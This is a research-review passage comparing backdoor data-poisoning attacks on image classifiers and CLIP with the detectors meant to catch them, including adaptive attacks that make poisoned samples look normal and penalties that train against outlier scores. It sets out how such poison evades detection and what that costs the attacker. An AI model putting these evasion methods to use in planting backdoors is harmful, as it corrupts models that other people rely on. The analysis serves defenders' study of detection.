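In a backdoor attack, the defender's own training separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker who controls only some of the data can prevent this. They designed two attacks, one with a blended pattern and one with small patches, that discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone. The features of a poisoned image then still reflect what the picture shows.

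They tested four detectors on CIFAR-10, using 150 images (0.3% of the training set) to plant the backdoor. All four look for a suspicious group within a class. SCAn tests whether a class contains two distinct groups, and SPECTRE refines spectral signatures with more robust statistics. The table shows the share of the 150 images that each detector removed.

| Detector | Six ordinary attacks | Adaptive blend | Adaptive patch |
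|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

SPECTRE's collapse is the most striking, as it caught none of the 150 poisoned images in three runs against the adaptive patch. It removes 225 images from whichever class looks most suspicious, and choosing 225 at random from the target class would catch about 7 of the poisoned ones. The most likely explanation is that SPECTRE searched the wrong class, rather than failing to find the poisoned images within the right one.

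Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the flat boundary that best divided poisoned from clean images. With these attacks, the two groups were much closer than in ordinary attacks but still differed. They left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can make the groups indistinguishable. Attackers who also control training have come closer to doing so.

How well the attacks evaded detection also depended on the network and dataset. On VGG-16, an older type of image network, spectral signatures still detected 59% of the poisoned samples from the adaptive blend attack and 53% of those from the adaptive patch attack, while removing about 4% of the clean images.

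Qi and colleagues did not test LOF, isolation forest or LID, and it isn't clear how well these would have detected the attacks. The attacks scatter the poisoned images, which should make a density-ratio method such as LOF more effective by reducing masking, but they also move the images closer to clean ones, which should make it less effective. LOF might still find the scattered images if they ended up in sparse regions between classes.

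### How newer detectors do on the same attack

Yang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of detectors included both the adaptive blend and the ordinary blended attack. The next table gives the share of poisoned samples the detectors caught. Both attacks poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the adaptive attack poisoned 0.3% of Tiny ImageNet. These rates exclude the altered images that the adaptive attack uses for concealment, which are as numerous as the poisoned samples.

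| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adaptive | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, adaptive | Tiny ImageNet, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 96.4% | Failed | 99.6% | Failed | Failed |
| FLARE | 97.8% | 1.0% | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Beatrix | 96.2% | 40.8% | 76.8% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| SPECTRE | 99.8% | 83.4% | 20.2% | 17.2% | 56.0% |
| Confusion training | 100% | 0% | 100% | 98.6% | 85.0% |
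| AGPD | 97.8% | 97.0% | 99.4% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
| SCR | 100% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 98.7% |

In the table, "failed" means that SCAn did not identify the poisoned class. Beatrix checks for unusual relationships between features. Confusion training adds clean images with wrong labels so that the network can fit little except the poisoned samples. AGPD examines the gradients of a network's activations. The table does not include LOF, isolation forest or LID.

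SCAn, FLARE and Beatrix performed much worse against the attack designed to blend in than against the ordinary attack on both datasets where the two can be compared fairly. AGPD and SCR were little affected, so the poisoned images still differed from clean ones in ways that some methods could detect. However, AGPD also flagged a third of the clean images in Tiny ImageNet, which makes its result there less useful than it looks.

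SPECTRE did far better on CIFAR-10 than in the 2022 test. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, which supports the idea that its main problem in the 2022 test was finding the class. They also used more than three times as many poisoned images, which makes the attack easier to detect. On CIFAR-100, SPECTRE did badly even against the ordinary attack. The 500 poisoned images joined a class of about 500, so they were no longer a minority.

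An attacker may still be able to evade SCR despite its success. SCR's designers ran the comparison, and the adaptive blend they tested dates from 2022 and targets older detectors. SCR also uses class labels and clean samples, which an unsupervised defender lacks. It looks for a shared direction, so it could detect a small shift common to hundreds of images that LOF, isolation forest and LID miss.

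### An attacker who trains against SLOF

Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew that the defender would use SLOF. This attacker controlled the training of the CLIP model and added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = CLIP loss + SLOF of the poisoned images

Training should then favour features that give the poisoned images low outlier scores. But SLOF's AUC rose from 99.86% to 100%, while the model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.00% to 15.94%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their detector is robust to such attacks. They argue that the penalty can lower a sample's score only in a particular neighbourhood, and that an attacker can't account for every neighbourhood that random batches might produce from millions of images.

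The test covered only one trigger (the patch), one poisoning rate (0.01%) and one form of penalty. With about 230 poisoned images, the rise in AUC is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the penalty helped the detector.

More importantly, the penalty may hardly have affected training. With batches of 1,024 and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, only about 10% of random batches contain any poisoned image. Each poisoned image would have contributed to the penalty about 30 times over the 30 passes through the data. An attacker who controls training could put poisoned images in every batch and give the penalty more weight.

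A strong enough penalty should have lowered the AUC, even if it also removed the backdoor. In the public CLIP model that Li and colleagues examined for TraceGuard, poisoned images from four of five attacks had almost the same density as clean ones. An attacker who only wanted to evade SLOF could aim for similar features. The important question is how much of the backdoor survives as the AUC falls towards 50%, which can't be measured in a test where the AUC doesn't fall.

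The argument about neighbourhoods is also weaker than it sounds, because a penalty averaged over random batches could work without covering every possible combination of images, just as CLIP's training does. If poisoned images had the same distribution of features as clean ones, they would look normal in every batch.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that control over training is unrealistic for someone who can only poison data. Their test isn't strong evidence for the defender, as it would be if an attacker had used this extra power well and still failed. It also doesn't try different poison, which is the option a data poisoner does have. The two attacks by Qi and colleagues work entirely through the data.

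### The defeat of LID as a detector of adversarial examples

Ma and colleagues had already drawn a similar conclusion about LID, but it didn't last. Their attack that penalised high LID nearly always failed, which they took as a sign that their detector was hard to evade.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that the attack had failed because its search got stuck. Gradient descent can reduce LID only by changing the distances to an image's current neighbours. Those neighbours can change as the image moves, so the direction that looks best at one step may not lead to a low score. SLOF also depends on neighbours that can change, so Huang and colleagues' penalty may have had the same problem.

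Athalye and colleagues then defeated the detector with a simpler attack that ignored LID. They made adversarial images that the network misclassified with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of the adversarial images as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified ones. They concluded that high LID might be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of all adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues had told them that LID was not intended as a defence.

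Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the same 2018 conference, seven of which relied on making gradients unhelpful to an attacker. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Some of these defences used randomness, which the attacks overcame by averaging over many random draws. Random batches may therefore be less of an obstacle than Huang and colleagues suggest.

Adversarial images can evade LID, but that doesn't show that poisoned training images can evade SLOF. Someone making an adversarial image has the trained network and can adjust the image until it works. A data poisoner has to choose the images before the defender trains the network, so they can't see the resulting features. They could practise on a similar network, but the defender's network may represent the same images differently.

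Lin and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse dynamic between empirical defences and adaptive attackers. Their noise-based score is guaranteed to detect a poisoned sample only if the attack meets a mathematical condition.

### What blending in costs the attacker

Qi and colleagues found that making poisoned samples look normal weakens some backdoors more than others but does not always ruin them, so defenders cannot ignore such attacks. The next table compares their attacks with ordinary versions that use the same kind of trigger. Success rates are for models trained without a defence.

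| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adaptive | Caught by SPECTRE, ordinary | Caught by SPECTRE, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blended | 89.0% | 76.5% | 96.4% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 100% | 98.8% | 94.7% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, blended | 86.4% | 82.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, blended | 93.1% | 60.8% | 100% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the patch attack lost almost nothing by blending in with clean samples, while the blended attack lost 12.5 percentage points. The loss was much larger on ImageNet photographs. On traffic signs, SPECTRE missed both the ordinary attack and the adaptive version, so adapting the attack gave no advantage against SPECTRE.

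An attack meant to get past a filter should be judged by how often it succeeds after filtering rather than without a defence. Blending in helps the attacker only if the filter would otherwise have worked. When Qi and colleagues filtered the CIFAR-10 data with SPECTRE and retrained the network, the ordinary blended attack succeeded 5.7% of the time and the adaptive one 69.0%. With spectral signatures, which catches less of the ordinary poison, the rates were almost equal, at 58.6% and 62.0%.

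The adaptive attacks also had to alter two to three times as many images as the ordinary ones, because they include extra images that help to hide those that plant the backdoor. When Qi and colleagues used 450 of these extra images for the blended attack, SPECTRE caught none of the poison, but the attack's success rate without a defence fell to 56.5%. Using less poison in the ordinary blended attack did not hide it as well. With only 50 poisoned images, it succeeded 69.7% of the time, and SPECTRE still caught 84% of those images.

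Needing two or three times as many poisoned samples isn't much of an obstacle when the training data comes from the web. At the 2023 prices that Carlini and colleagues reported, tripling a poisoning rate of 0.01% would have cost less than $1,000.

But an attacker can't keep adding poison to make up for a lower success rate. With around 1,000 images planting the backdoor, or 2% of CIFAR-10, the adaptive attacks became much easier to detect, because the network learned a strong response to the trigger anyway. For a density ratio with a fixed k, however, more poison eventually makes detection harder. Using both kinds of detector might therefore narrow the range of poison amounts that escape detection, although both could still miss a small number of well-hidden samples.

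A backdoor that evades detectors looking for groups in feature space can still be vulnerable to other defences. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network and then removes its effect, cut the success rate of the adaptive patch attack from 97.5% to 2.2%. It barely affected the adaptive blend attack, which still succeeded 72.4% of the time.

Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. Malware poison placed in a dense benign region evaded isolation forest, but this placement greatly reduced the attack's success rate at first and reduced it much less later. The clean-label attack on CLIP's vision transformer was hard to detect but seldom worked. It was not designed to evade outlier scores, so it doesn't show how well a deliberately hidden attack on CLIP would work.
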